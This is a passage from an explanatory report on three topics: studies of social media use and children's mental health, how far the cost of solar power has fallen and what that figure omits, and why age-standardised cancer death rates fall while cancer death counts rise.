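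Recent studies disagree about whether social media use harms children's mental health. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This counts against Odgers's explanation, at least for young adolescents. In January 2026, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported that they had followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later. Both teams relied on children's own reports of their use, which are often inaccurate, and neither could rule out that some other change in a child's life affected both use and symptoms.

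Spain offers somewhat better causal evidence because fibre broadband reached its provinces at different times. Esther Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found that faster internet increased hospital diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders among adolescent girls but not boys. Doctors make these diagnoses, so they don't depend on how girls describe their mood in a survey, although families may have become more willing to seek help over the same years.

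Restricting phones at school may do little for pupils' mental wellbeing. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools and found that wellbeing was no better where the rules were strict, although pupils who spent more time on their phones overall fared worse. A stronger test of Haidt's collective argument is under way in Australia, which barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. If his argument is right, the benefits there should be larger than those of paying individuals to quit social media.

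### Gains and losses for different people

The African and American studies can both be right, because the internet can have different effects on different people. Bahia and colleagues compared Nigerian households with and without a mobile signal. Braghieri and his co-authors studied students who already had internet access and measured how one more website affected them. A farmer who can check prices for the first time may gain a lot from the internet, while a 14-year-old in a rich country who spends four hours a day comparing herself with strangers online may be worse off for it.

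The average effect of the internet on wellbeing can be close to zero even if it helps some people and harms others. If 80% of people gain 0.1 standard deviations of wellbeing and 20% lose 0.3, the average gain is 0.02, which would be hard to detect in most surveys. Researchers who reported only that average would conclude that the internet makes little difference, even though it had substantially harmed a fifth of the population.

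The same person can also both gain and lose from being online. The median user in Allcott's first experiment wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, even though leaving made people slightly happier on average. Economists usually treat such a price as a measure of how much good a product does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested that assumption with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok while their classmates stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave.

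## How far has the cost of solar power fallen, and what does the figure leave out?

Solar power, like internet access, is a means to better living standards rather than an outcome. People quote its cost in three ways that are easy to confuse. The panel price, per watt of capacity, covers only the panel. The installed cost, per kilowatt, adds everything else needed to build a plant, such as frames, cables, labour and permits. The levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) also takes account of upkeep, interest and how much electricity the plant generates over its life.

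| Measure | 2000 | 2010 | Latest | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel price per watt (2021 dollars) | $5.66 | $2.15 | $0.26 in 2022 | 88% |
| Installed cost per kilowatt (2025 dollars) | no IRENA figure | $5,399 | $667 in 2025 | 88% |
| LCOE per megawatt-hour (2025 dollars) | no IRENA figure | $408 | $44 in 2025 | 89% |

The panel prices come from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), which copies a series that begins in 1975 at $115 per watt. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains that the series joins three sources and uses European benchmark prices from 2010, so the later prices aren't a world average. The price fell by 95% between 2000 and 2022, but not steadily. It was no lower in 2008 than in 2004, because silicon was scarce, and then almost halved in two years.

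The other two rows come from IRENA's latest annual report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). The average installed cost in 2024 was $708 per kilowatt in 2025 dollars, or $691 in 2024 dollars, 87% less than in 2010. It fell another 6% in 2025, while the LCOE rose about 1%, which IRENA treats as no change. The previous edition gave the 2010 LCOE as $417 in 2024 dollars. Inflation alone would have raised that figure, so the new value of $408 must reflect a revision of the data or methods.

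Panels are now a minor part of the cost of building a solar plant. In the countries for which Dardour and colleagues break down installed costs, panels and inverters (which convert a panel's current into the kind the grid uses) together make up about 35% on average. Even free panels would therefore cut the average cost by no more than about a third.

### From the cost of a plant to the cost of power

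Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, write the LCOE in a form that is easy to calculate by hand:

LCOE = (I × C + O) ÷ Y

Here I is the installed cost per kilowatt, O is the yearly cost of upkeep and Y is the electricity that each kilowatt generates in a year. C is the capital recovery factor, the share of the installed cost that investors must receive each year to get their money back with interest. At interest rate r over n years,

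C = r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

This gives the same result as dividing discounted lifetime costs by discounted lifetime output.

An example solar plant costs $691 per kilowatt to build, runs for 25 years and needs an illustrative $13 per kilowatt a year for upkeep. Its capacity factor is 17%, meaning that its average output is 17% of its maximum, mostly because of nights, clouds and low sun. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, each kilowatt of capacity therefore generates about 1,489 kilowatt-hours (0.17 × 8,760).

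At 5% interest, C is 0.071, so investors need $49 a year. Upkeep brings the total to $62, which, divided by 1,489 kilowatt-hours, gives about $42 per megawatt-hour. At 12% interest, C is 0.1275, investors need $88 a year, and power from the same plant costs $68 per megawatt-hour. With no interest, it would cost $27. Interest therefore accounts for about a third of the cost at the 5% rate and 60% at the 12% rate.

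The formula also helps to explain why the LCOE has stayed at $43 or $44 since 2023 while installed costs fell by 16%. Dardour and colleagues attribute the flat LCOE in 2025 to higher financing costs in China, where the government replaced guaranteed prices for solar power with market prices, and to a fall in the average capacity factor from 17.4% to 16.5%. The LCOE fell in 10 of the 15 largest markets. But IRENA estimates financing costs with a model instead of using the terms of actual loans, so the flat LCOE is less certain than the fall in installed costs.

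### Why is the same panel's power dearer in Africa?

In IRENA's model, a project with a guaranteed buyer pays about 3% interest after inflation in the United States or Australia and more than 10% in the riskiest economies. Lenders charge more where they fear inflation, default or a government that won't honour its contracts.

More sunshine can offset only part of the effect of higher interest rates. At 12% interest, the plant in the example would need a capacity factor of about 28% to match its $42 cost at 5%. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical range for solar at 10–25%.

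| 2025 averages | Installed cost per kilowatt | LCOE per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| India | $545 | $35 |
| China | $533 | $36 |
| Brazil | $672 | $37 |
| Africa | $837 | $52 |
| Europe | $823 | $59 |
| United States | $1,180 | $62 |

Solar power in Africa costs about 50% more than in India or China, partly because plants cost more to build. It is still slightly cheaper than in Europe, presumably because Africa gets more sun. Africa's LCOE has fallen by 77% since 2015, more than any other region's. But the $52 average covers only plants that developers managed to build. It excludes projects that couldn't get a loan at an affordable rate, so it probably understates the cost a typical African developer would face.

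Researchers disagree about how much finance matters compared with sunshine. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that capacity factors explain about half of the variation in solar costs between countries, and interest rates only a quarter. Dardour and colleagues call the cost of capital the main constraint in developing countries. Both could be right, because Baumgärtner and Farmer's data come mostly from richer countries, where interest rates differ less.

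### Learning curves

Solar panels have become cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed this pattern in aircraft production, and economists now express it as Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^−b. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) reports a learning rate of 20% for Wright's aircraft, which corresponds to a b of 0.32.

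Earlier studies of solar panels arrived at almost the same rate, 20.2% on average, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). More recent data suggest a higher one. In Gapminder's table, cumulative solar capacity rose from 1.1 gigawatts in 2000 to 1,047 in 2022, nearly ten doublings, while the panel price fell from $5.66 to $0.26. That gives

b = ln(5.66 ÷ 0.26) ÷ ln(1,047 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.45

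and a learning rate of about 27%. The choice of years matters a great deal. The same calculation gives 7% for 2000–07, when silicon became scarce, and 34% for 2007–22.

Dardour and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 34% for the installed cost of whole solar plants worldwide. Their regional rates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. This gap probably overstates any difference in how fast builders learned, because Europe could buy panels from manufacturers that were learning by supplying the whole world.

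A learning curve also doesn't prove that making more panels lowers their cost. Panel output grew roughly exponentially while costs fell roughly exponentially, so a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of output, fits about as well. This rule is often called Moore's law, after a similar regularity in computer chips. The difference matters for policy because if output drives down costs, a government that subsidises panels makes them cheaper for everyone later, but if costs fall with time anyway, it could have waited. Baumgärtner and Farmer point to a study of American production during the Second World War, when military demand rather than falling prices raised output. The study found that extra demand did lower costs, but that time alone predicted them about as well. Larger output therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the fall in solar costs.

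### What made panels cheaper?

A better way to find causes is to look inside the panel. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built a cost model from engineering data for 1980, 2001 and 2012. In simplified form, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)

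In the model, the cost was $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Many parts of the equation changed at once, and the effect of each depended on the others. A more efficient panel, for instance, saves less money if silicon has already become cheap. Kavlak and her co-authors therefore weighted each change by a kind of average of the costs at the beginning and end of the period. Between 2001 and 2012, that average was about $2.21 per watt, and efficiency (the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity) rose from 13% to 15.2%. Efficiency therefore contributed $2.21 × ln(15.2 ÷ 13), or $0.35 of the $3.00 fall.

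| Contribution to the fall in panel costs | 1980–2001 | 2001–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7% | 7% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Before 2001 the savings came mostly from better technology and cheaper materials. After that, larger factories were the biggest source of savings. A typical factory could make panels with a combined capacity of 13 megawatts a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Under the model's assumption that doubling a factory's output cuts labour, electricity and equipment costs per panel by 17%, this growth alone would have reduced those costs by more than 60%.

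The team then grouped these changes by cause. Research and development contributed most over the whole period, and economies of scale contributed nearly as much after 2001. Learning on the factory floor, the usual explanation for learning curves, contributed less. The team also attributed a large share of the fall to policies that created demand for panels, because a growing market encouraged firms to build bigger factories and pay for research. That share is less certain than the engineering results because the data couldn't separate public from private research. The team assumed that half of the gains from research were private and due to these policies.

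In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019), a pioneer of solar cell research, objects that the method misses chance combinations of people and events. He argues that without them, solar power would probably still be expensive. One of his former students, Shi Zhengrong, returned to China and founded Suntech, which became one of the world's largest panel makers. A cost equation can show that factories grew, but not whether they would have grown without people like Shi.

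### Germany, China and the forecasters

Germany created much of the early demand for solar panels. From 2000, a law guaranteed owners of new panels about €0.50 for each kilowatt-hour they fed into the grid over 20 years. This was many times the cost of coal power, and German consumers paid for it through a surcharge on their bills. Chinese companies, helped by cheap land and credit from local governments, built factories largely to serve subsidised buyers in Germany and its neighbours. China later became the largest buyer of panels, and now has more than 90% of the world's capacity to make them.

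If China made solar power 5 times cheaper, as Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate, it accounts for about 17% of the fall in cost since 1957 and 70% of the fall since 2006. These shares compare logarithms, because successive cost reductions multiply. Baumgärtner and Farmer instead calculate a share of only about 0.05%, which is misleading. They estimate that solar power became 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005 and another 10 times cheaper since, attribute half of that 10 to China, and divide the resulting 5 by the total of 10,000. The logarithmic shares are also rough, because the factor of 5 rests on a comparison with panel prices in protected markets such as Japan.

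Few established forecasters expected the cost of solar power to fall so far. In 2010 the Swiss electricity company Axpo estimated that solar power would cost 30–42 Swiss cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016). In 2025 power from large solar plants in Germany, which isn't much sunnier than Switzerland, already cost about 6.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

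The models that climate scientists use to plan emissions cuts had similar errors. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models with their own forecast, and 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs than the forecast. Several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. The main problem was outdated starting prices, which modellers can easily correct.

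Simple extrapolation did better, but past trends are not guaranteed to continue. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12–15 if costs depend on output and growth slows. They assume constant interest rates. LCOE has been flat since 2023, which shows how much that assumption can matter.

### Power at night and in winter

A kilowatt-hour produced at noon in June counts the same in the LCOE as one produced on a January evening. Dardour and colleagues report that more than 90% of new large renewable projects in 2025 were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, but unlike solar panels, fossil-fuel plants can also run after dark. Solar plants on the same grid all produce most at the same hours. When there are many of them, the midday market price can fall to zero or below, and grid operators may have to switch some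 panels off.

Batteries can store midday power for the evening, and their price is falling faster than the price of panels. A large battery that can run for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, 30% less than in 2024 and 95% less than in 2010. About a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity completed in 2025 came with batteries.

IRENA (2026) estimated that, at good sites, the cost of constant power from solar panels and batteries alone fell from more than $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to $54–82 in 2025. To deliver a steady 1 gigawatt, a plant under construction at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates will have 5.2 gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to supply that output for 19 hours. Its power will cost an estimated $70 per megawatt-hour.

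These estimates assume 95% reliability, meaning the plant supplies 95% of the electricity a customer needs over a year. The missing 5% equals about 18 days of demand, and much of it may fall in the same cloudy weeks. The good sites are also in places such as the Thar Desert in India and central Oman. In northern Europe, panels produce little for months in winter. A battery that stored summer power for January would charge and discharge once a year instead of every day, so its cost per megawatt-hour delivered would be hundreds of times higher.

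But no grid needs every plant to run constantly. Wind often blows when the sun doesn't shine, and power lines can bring electricity from elsewhere. IRENA therefore regards its estimates as an upper bound on the cost of making up for solar power's variability. They exclude other grid costs, such as any new lines needed to reach distant solar plants.

Whether solar power with batteries is cheaper than fossil fuels depends on the country. In China, estimates of its cost are well below the $70–85 per megawatt-hour for power from a new coal plant, though existing coal plants produce power for $50–65. The case for solar is weaker in the United States, where constant solar power at a site in Nevada would cost $113. IRENA's May report puts power from new American gas plants at $102, but its July report gives $102 as the world average and about $53 as the American cost. If the July figure is right,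 gas is still much cheaper than solar at the Nevada site.

Costs at operating plants provide a check on the models. PV Tech's *IRENA* reports that 17 American projects with solar panels and batteries averaged $79 per megawatt-hour. Their batteries hold less than two hours of the panels' full output, enough to cover the evening peak but not the night.

### Panels sold below cost

Part of the recent fall in panel prices came from manufacturers' losses rather than better technology. Chinese firms built far more factories than the market needed, and panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. By 2025 many firms were selling panels for roughly what they cost to make, or less. Their shareholders and lenders were in effect subsidising buyers abroad, which can't last. China has since restrained production, and in April 2026 it ended a 9% tax refund on exported panels. Prices in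 Europe rose by 5–14% in early 2026.

This affects the cost of electricity less than one might expect. The cheapest panels sell for about seven cents a watt. If panel prices rose by five cents a watt, the plant in the earlier example would cost $50 more per kilowatt, which at 5% interest would add about $2.40 per megawatt-hour. However, panel quality may have suffered in ways the price doesn't reflect, since factory inspectors have found more serious faults at some newer manufacturing sites.

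The price also leaves out how manufacturers treat workers. Around 2020, the Chinese region of Xinjiang made about 45% of the world's solar-grade silicon. *In Broad Daylight* (2021), by Laura Murphy and Nyrola Elimä of Sheffield Hallam University, reported that silicon producers there had taken part in state programmes that place Uyghurs in jobs they can't freely refuse. The Chinese government denies that the work is forced. Independent inspectors can't work freely in Xinjiang, so the number of people affected is unknown. Since 2022 the United States has barred goods from the region unless importers can show that they were made without forced labour.

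### Do households benefit?

A household's electricity bill also covers power lines, taxes and the supplier's costs. Suppose a family pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 12 cents is for generation. If solar plants take over a third of the supply at half the previous cost, generation becomes 2 cents cheaper and the bill falls by about 7%. The family may not get even that saving, because in many markets the most expensive plant needed at a given hour, often one that burns gas, sets the price for all the others. The family may also still be paying for older solar plants under contracts from when panels were expensive.

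People who buy their own panels gain more directly. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of Chinese panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, largely because grid electricity had become expensive. But families who could afford panels now buy less from the grid, leaving more of its fixed costs to those who couldn't.

The cost of power from a large plant may hardly matter to people without electricity. By international estimates, about 670 million people lacked electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Many live far from a power line, and a small solar kit with a panel, a battery and a few lamps costs much more per watt than a large solar plant. Michael Grimm and colleagues tested whether such kits help by giving them to randomly chosen households in rural Rwanda. These households spent less on energy than the comparison group and showed some signs of better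 health. Many families would have struggled to afford a kit themselves.

A larger supply of power doesn't guarantee larger gains. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered randomly chosen communities in rural Kenya subsidised connections to the national grid and found little effect on incomes, health or children's learning over the next few years. Most of the newly connected families were too poor to buy appliances that use much power.

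## Why can cancer death rates fall while cancer deaths rise?

The US cancer death rate has fallen by about 29% since 2000. Yet about 553,000 Americans died of cancer in 2000, and 626,140 are projected to die of it in 2026. The number of deaths is rising because the country has more people than it had in 2000, more of them are old, and cancer mostly kills old people. The published death rate is adjusted for population size and age, so it can fall while the number of deaths rises.

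### How age standardisation works

Suppose a country has only two age groups, and statisticians record cancer deaths per 100,000 people in each.

| | Young people | Their death rate | Old people | Their death rate | Crude death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 90% | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 145 |
| Later | 80% | 40 | 20% | 800 | 192 |

The crude rate is all cancer deaths divided by the whole population. It rises from 145 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000) to 192 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 800), an increase of about a third, although people of any given age are 20% less likely to die of cancer than before.

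To remove the effect of ageing, statisticians apply the later death rates to the earlier mix of ages. That gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 800, or 116, which is 20% below 145. The general formula is

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is the death rate in one age group and each w is that group's share of a fixed reference population. American statisticians use the US population of 2000 as the reference, with many narrow age groups instead of two.

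The choice of reference population can affect the size of the fall. With the later population as the reference, the rate in the example falls from 240 to 192. That is also a 20% fall, but only because both groups improved equally. If the rate had dropped by 40% among the young and 10% among the old, the standardised rate would have fallen by 19% with the earlier population as the reference and 15% with the later one.

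A hospital manager deciding how many cancer beds to provide needs the crude rate or the number of deaths. The age-standardised rate is better for judging whether people are less likely to die of cancer than their parents were at the same age.

### The fall in the United States

The standardised US cancer death rate was 34% lower in 2023 than at its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Most of the fall came after 2000. The rate declined by roughly 0.8% a year in the 1990s and 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2023.

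The crude rate, which is deaths divided by population, has fallen much less, from about 196 per 100,000 in 2000 to 183 in 2026, or 7%. Because the population has aged, death counts alone don't show most of the improvement.

News reports often express the decline in death rates as a number of lives saved. The American Cancer Society estimates that the decline averted about 4.8 million deaths between 1991 and 2023. To make such an estimate, statisticians multiply each age group's death rate in the peak year by the number of people of that age in each later year. This gives the number of deaths that would have occurred if the rates had not improved. They then subtract each year's actual deaths and add up the differences.

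If the country in the example has a million people in both periods, its cancer deaths rise by 470, from 1,450 to 1,920 a year. At the earlier death rates, its population in the later period, which is older, would have had 2,400 deaths a year, so by this method the country averted 480 deaths a year.

The method assumes that, without progress, death rates would have stayed at their peak for three decades. Nobody can check that assumption, and the result depends heavily on the starting year. If the baseline were the death rates of 2000 instead of 1991, the American total would be roughly 2.7 million averted deaths, assuming a steady decline. The peak was also partly due to smoking, which had pushed the rate up for most of the 20th century, and many of the averted deaths are ones that cigarettes would have caused.

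Men account for about two-thirds of the cancer deaths averted in the United States, 3.26 million compared with 1.56 million for women, according to ScienceAlert. The split is almost the same in the European Union, where *Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimated that 4.96 million deaths were averted between 1989 and 2021, using a projection for the last year. Lung cancer accounted for 1.16 million of the averted deaths among European men and none among women, probably because women there took up smoking later than men and were still dying of it.

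### Cancer deaths worldwide

The main source for global cancer trends is the Global Burden of Disease study. Its latest cancer analysis, *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), estimates that 10.4 million people died of cancer in 2023, 74% more than in 1990. Over the same years, the age-standardised death rate fell by 24%, while the crude rate, calculated from the deaths and the world's population, rose by about 15%, from 112 to 129 per 100,000.

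On these figures, population growth alone would have raised the number of cancer deaths by about 52%, and ageing would have raised it by about half. Together they would have more than doubled the total, but lower death rates at given ages reduced that total by about a quarter. Part of the ageing is good news, since it comes from people surviving childhood infections and heart attacks and so living long enough to get cancer.

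More than a third of the fall in the world's standardised cancer death rate came from stomach cancer, whose death rate dropped by 56%. Lung cancer contributed about a sixth. Researchers mostly link the decline in stomach cancer to refrigeration, less salted food and fewer infections with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, so cancer medicine probably had little to do with much of the global improvement. In the European Union, stomach cancer accounts for about a third of the cancer deaths that La Vecchia and colleagues estimate were averted.

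The global fall did not reach poorer countries. The table groups countries by their recent income level.

| Country group | Deaths in 2023 | Change in deaths since 1990 | Standardised rate in 2023 | Change in rate since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 3.5 million | +38% | 124 | −27% |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.1 million | +69% | 109 | −34% |
| Lower-middle-income | 2.2 million | +196% | 94 | +17% |
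| Low-income | 0.5 million | +171% | 121 | +14% |
| World | 10.4 million | +74% | 115 | −24% |

The number of cancer deaths nearly tripled in lower-middle-income countries. Ageing and population growth don't explain all of that increase, because the age-standardised death rate rose too. The 95% interval for the rise in the rate is 4% to 33%. For low-income countries, the interval runs from just below zero to 31%, so the rate there may not have risen.

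In the study's forecast, the past pattern continues. Between 2024 and 2050, annual deaths rise by about 75%, to 18.6 million, while the standardised rate falls by about 6%.

The other main source is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IARC and the American Cancer Society, estimates 9.8 million deaths in 2024. Its standardised rates are 106 per 100,000 for men and 73 for women, both below the Global Burden of Disease rate of 115 for both sexes combined. The two teams use different reference populations. IARC's dates from 1966 and contains few old people, which lowers its rates. The two estimates of the number of deaths differ by only about 6%.

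### How much do poor countries' figures rest on models?

Only about one country in four reports high-quality data on causes of death. Elsewhere, researchers sometimes have to rely on relatives' descriptions of the illness, as they do with child deaths, and a family may not be able to tell liver cancer from another liver disease.

Where death records are missing, the Global Burden of Disease team estimates cancer deaths from new diagnoses. If a local cancer registry lists 200 new cases and the team estimates that 70 people die for every 100 diagnosed, the result is 140 deaths. Any error in that ratio produces the same percentage error in the death estimate. The registry may also miss people who never reached a hospital.

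Washington, Moore and Ray‐Coquard (2026), in *Accurate data as the foundation of equitable cancer control*, report that only about a quarter of low-income countries have data from a cancer registry that covers a defined population, although running one costs an estimated one or two US cents per person in several poorer countries. They also point out that the two global teams disagree about which cancer is diagnosed most often, with the Global Burden of Disease study ranking breast cancer first and IARC ranking lung cancer first.

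Better diagnosis may account for some of the recorded increase in poor countries. A woman who died of ovarian cancer in 1990 may have been recorded as dying of unknown causes, while a similar death today is more likely to be recorded as cancer. The teams try to correct for vaguely recorded causes of death, but they have little to check the corrections against. The rise in poor countries is therefore far less certain than the fall in rich ones.

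### Why do survival rates mislead?

Reports on cancer often lead with survival rates instead of death rates. In January 2026 the American Cancer Society announced that, for the first time, 70% of patients survive at least five years after diagnosis, up from 49% in the mid-1970s and 63% in the mid-1990s. The latest figure covers people diagnosed in 2015–21 and compares their survival with that of similar people in the general population. Much of the gain probably reflects patients living longer, but survival rates can also rise without anyone living longer.

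Lead-time bias can make cancer survival look longer even when patients die at the same age. Suppose a man has a tumour that will cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. If doctors find it when he falls ill, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds it at 63 and treatment does no good, he still dies at 70, but his recorded survival rises to seven years, which counts as a success in the statistics. The extra four years come only from the earlier diagnosis.

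Overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have caused harm, has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. A new test then finds harmless tumours in 500 other people, all of whom survive. The survival rate rises to 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, although 600 people die in both cases. The extra 500 may also have unnecessary surgery.

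Thyroid cancer shows signs of this on a large scale. Its standardised rate of new cases worldwide rose by 47% between 1990 and 2023, while its death rate hardly changed. Sung and colleagues find that doctors diagnose it more than seven times as often in more developed countries as in less developed ones. Thyroid cancer ranks sixth in the world for new cases but causes only 0.5% of cancer deaths.

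These are Sung and colleagues' standardised rates per 100,000 for prostate and breast cancer, in countries grouped by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| | More developed countries | Less developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| New prostate cancers | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| Prostate cancer deaths | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| New breast cancers | 54.1 | 33.6 |
| Breast cancer deaths | 11.7 | 14.7 |

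Richer countries find nearly three times as many prostate cancers as poorer ones but have about the same death rate from the disease. Much of their apparent advantage in survival could therefore come from finding slow-growing tumours. Women in poorer countries get breast cancer less often but die of it more often, which overdiagnosis can't explain. Late diagnosis and poor access to treatment are much more likely causes. *Public health round-up* gives five-year breast cancer survival as 87% in high-income countries and around 42% in low-income ones, and at least part of that gap must be real.

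Survival rates by stage can also rise simply because scans improve. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) reports that five-year survival has risen since the mid-1990s from 54% to 69% for cancers that have spread nearby and from 17% to 35% for those that have spread to distant organs. Some of that increase can come from reclassifying patients. If a scan reveals a tiny distant tumour, doctors move the patient from the first group, where she was among the sickest, to the second, where she is among the healthiest. Average survival then rises in both groups.

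Some survival gains are too large for these biases to be the main cause, or are in cancers without routine screening. Survival for myeloma, a blood cancer with no routine screening programme, rose from 32% to 62%, most likely because of better drugs.

Death rates avoid lead-time bias because they count deaths in the whole population, regardless of when doctors made the diagnosis. Harmless tumours don't raise them, except when a doctor wrongly records one as the cause of death. But a falling death rate doesn't show whether fewer people got cancer or more of them recovered. Death rates also respond slowly to changes in risk, so lung cancer deaths today partly reflect how many people smoked decades ago.

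### What brought the American death rate down?

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (2024), Goddard, Feuer and colleagues used computer models of five common cancers to separate the effects of advances in prevention, screening and treatment. The models simulate how many Americans would have died of these cancers without any of these advances, and then add the advances back. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* gives the results.

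| Cancer | Expected deaths without advances | Deaths averted | Less smoking | Screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | 98% | – | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | – | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | – | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | – | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | – | 100% | – |

The advances averted 5.94 million deaths in total. Less smoking accounts for about 57% of them, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. The institute's headline finding, that prevention and screening averted eight in ten of these deaths, depends heavily on lung cancer. For the other four cancers together, screening accounts for about 55% of the averted deaths and treatment for about 45%.

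Goddard and her co-authors' total for five cancers is larger than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million for all cancers. The totals are compatible because they cover different years and compare actual deaths with different hypothetical scenarios. The society assumes that death rates stayed at their 1991 level, while Goddard's team models lung cancer deaths as if smoking had never declined.

The models probably understate how much treatment has helped cancer patients overall. The five cancers they cover cause less than half of American cancer deaths, and the others include leukaemia and myeloma, for which drugs have improved greatly. Treatment's share for lung cancer is also small partly because, as Goddard and colleagues note, lung cancer treatment before 2014 mostly eased symptoms. Survival for lung cancer that has spread to distant organs has since reached 10%, up from 2% in the mid-1990s,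 so treatment's share is probably higher for recent years.

Screening's contribution is harder to measure, because mammography and better breast cancer drugs spread at the same time. *Do we still need breast cancer screening* describes seven independent models in which screening accounted for 28% to 65% of the decline in American breast cancer deaths up to 2000. *Reflecting on 20 years of breast cancer modeling in CISNET* summarises a later comparison of six models, in which breast cancer mortality in 2012 was 39–58% lower than it would otherwise have been, and newer drugs had contributed more than screening since 1995. The teams modelled the same disease in the same country, so the wide ranges come from their assumptions about how tumours grow.

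Randomised trials provide a check that doesn't depend on those assumptions. In these trials, inviting women aged 50–70 for mammograms reduced their breast cancer mortality by about 20%, according to *Change in effectiveness of mammography screening with decreasing breast cancer mortality*. The largest effects came from trials before 1985, when doctors had few good treatments. As treatment improves, finding a tumour early may matter less, but the harm from false alarms and overdiagnosis remains, and Goddard and her co-authors' models don't include it.

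Vaccines have contributed little to the fall so far, mainly because cancer takes decades to develop. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, came into use in 2006. Inside Precision Medicine reports a 62% reduction in cervical cancer among young American women since then. Few women that young develop the disease, so the effect on the national death rate is still tiny. The effect could eventually be much larger in poor countries. Cervical cancer killed about 280,000 women worldwide in 2024. The share of girls who had received at least one vaccine dose rose from 17% in 2019 to 31% in 2024.

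### More diagnoses, including among younger adults

Although American cancer death rates are falling, the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) shows that the rate of new cases is rising for cancers of the breast, prostate, pancreas, mouth and lining of the womb, and among women for liver cancer and melanoma. Some of this rise may be overdiagnosis, especially for prostate cancer and melanoma. Excess body weight, which the society links to 8% of American cancer cases, is a more plausible cause for cancers of the womb lining and liver.

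Breast cancer incidence rose by 1.4% a year among women under 50 between 2013 and 2022, twice the pace among older women. The standardised death rate for all ages is a poor measure of trends among younger adults, because they account for so few cancer deaths. In the two-group example, suppose the death rate among the young had risen from 50 to 60 while the rate among the old fell from 1,000 to 800. The standardised rate would still have fallen from 145 to 134, even though risk had risen for nine people in ten.

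Colorectal cancer is the clearest case of a real increase. Among Americans under 50, both diagnoses and deaths have risen since the mid-2000s. More testing could explain the rise in diagnoses but not in deaths. Researchers suspect diet, obesity and changes in gut bacteria, but haven't settled on a cause. The absolute risk is still low, and 88% of Americans diagnosed with cancer are 50 or older.

### Gaps between groups of Americans

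Five-year survival among Black Americans rose from 27% in the early 1960s to 66% for recent diagnoses, while among White Americans it rose from 39% to 71%. The gap narrowed from 12 percentage points to 5. Earlier diagnosis in one group can distort that comparison, so death rates are again a better measure.

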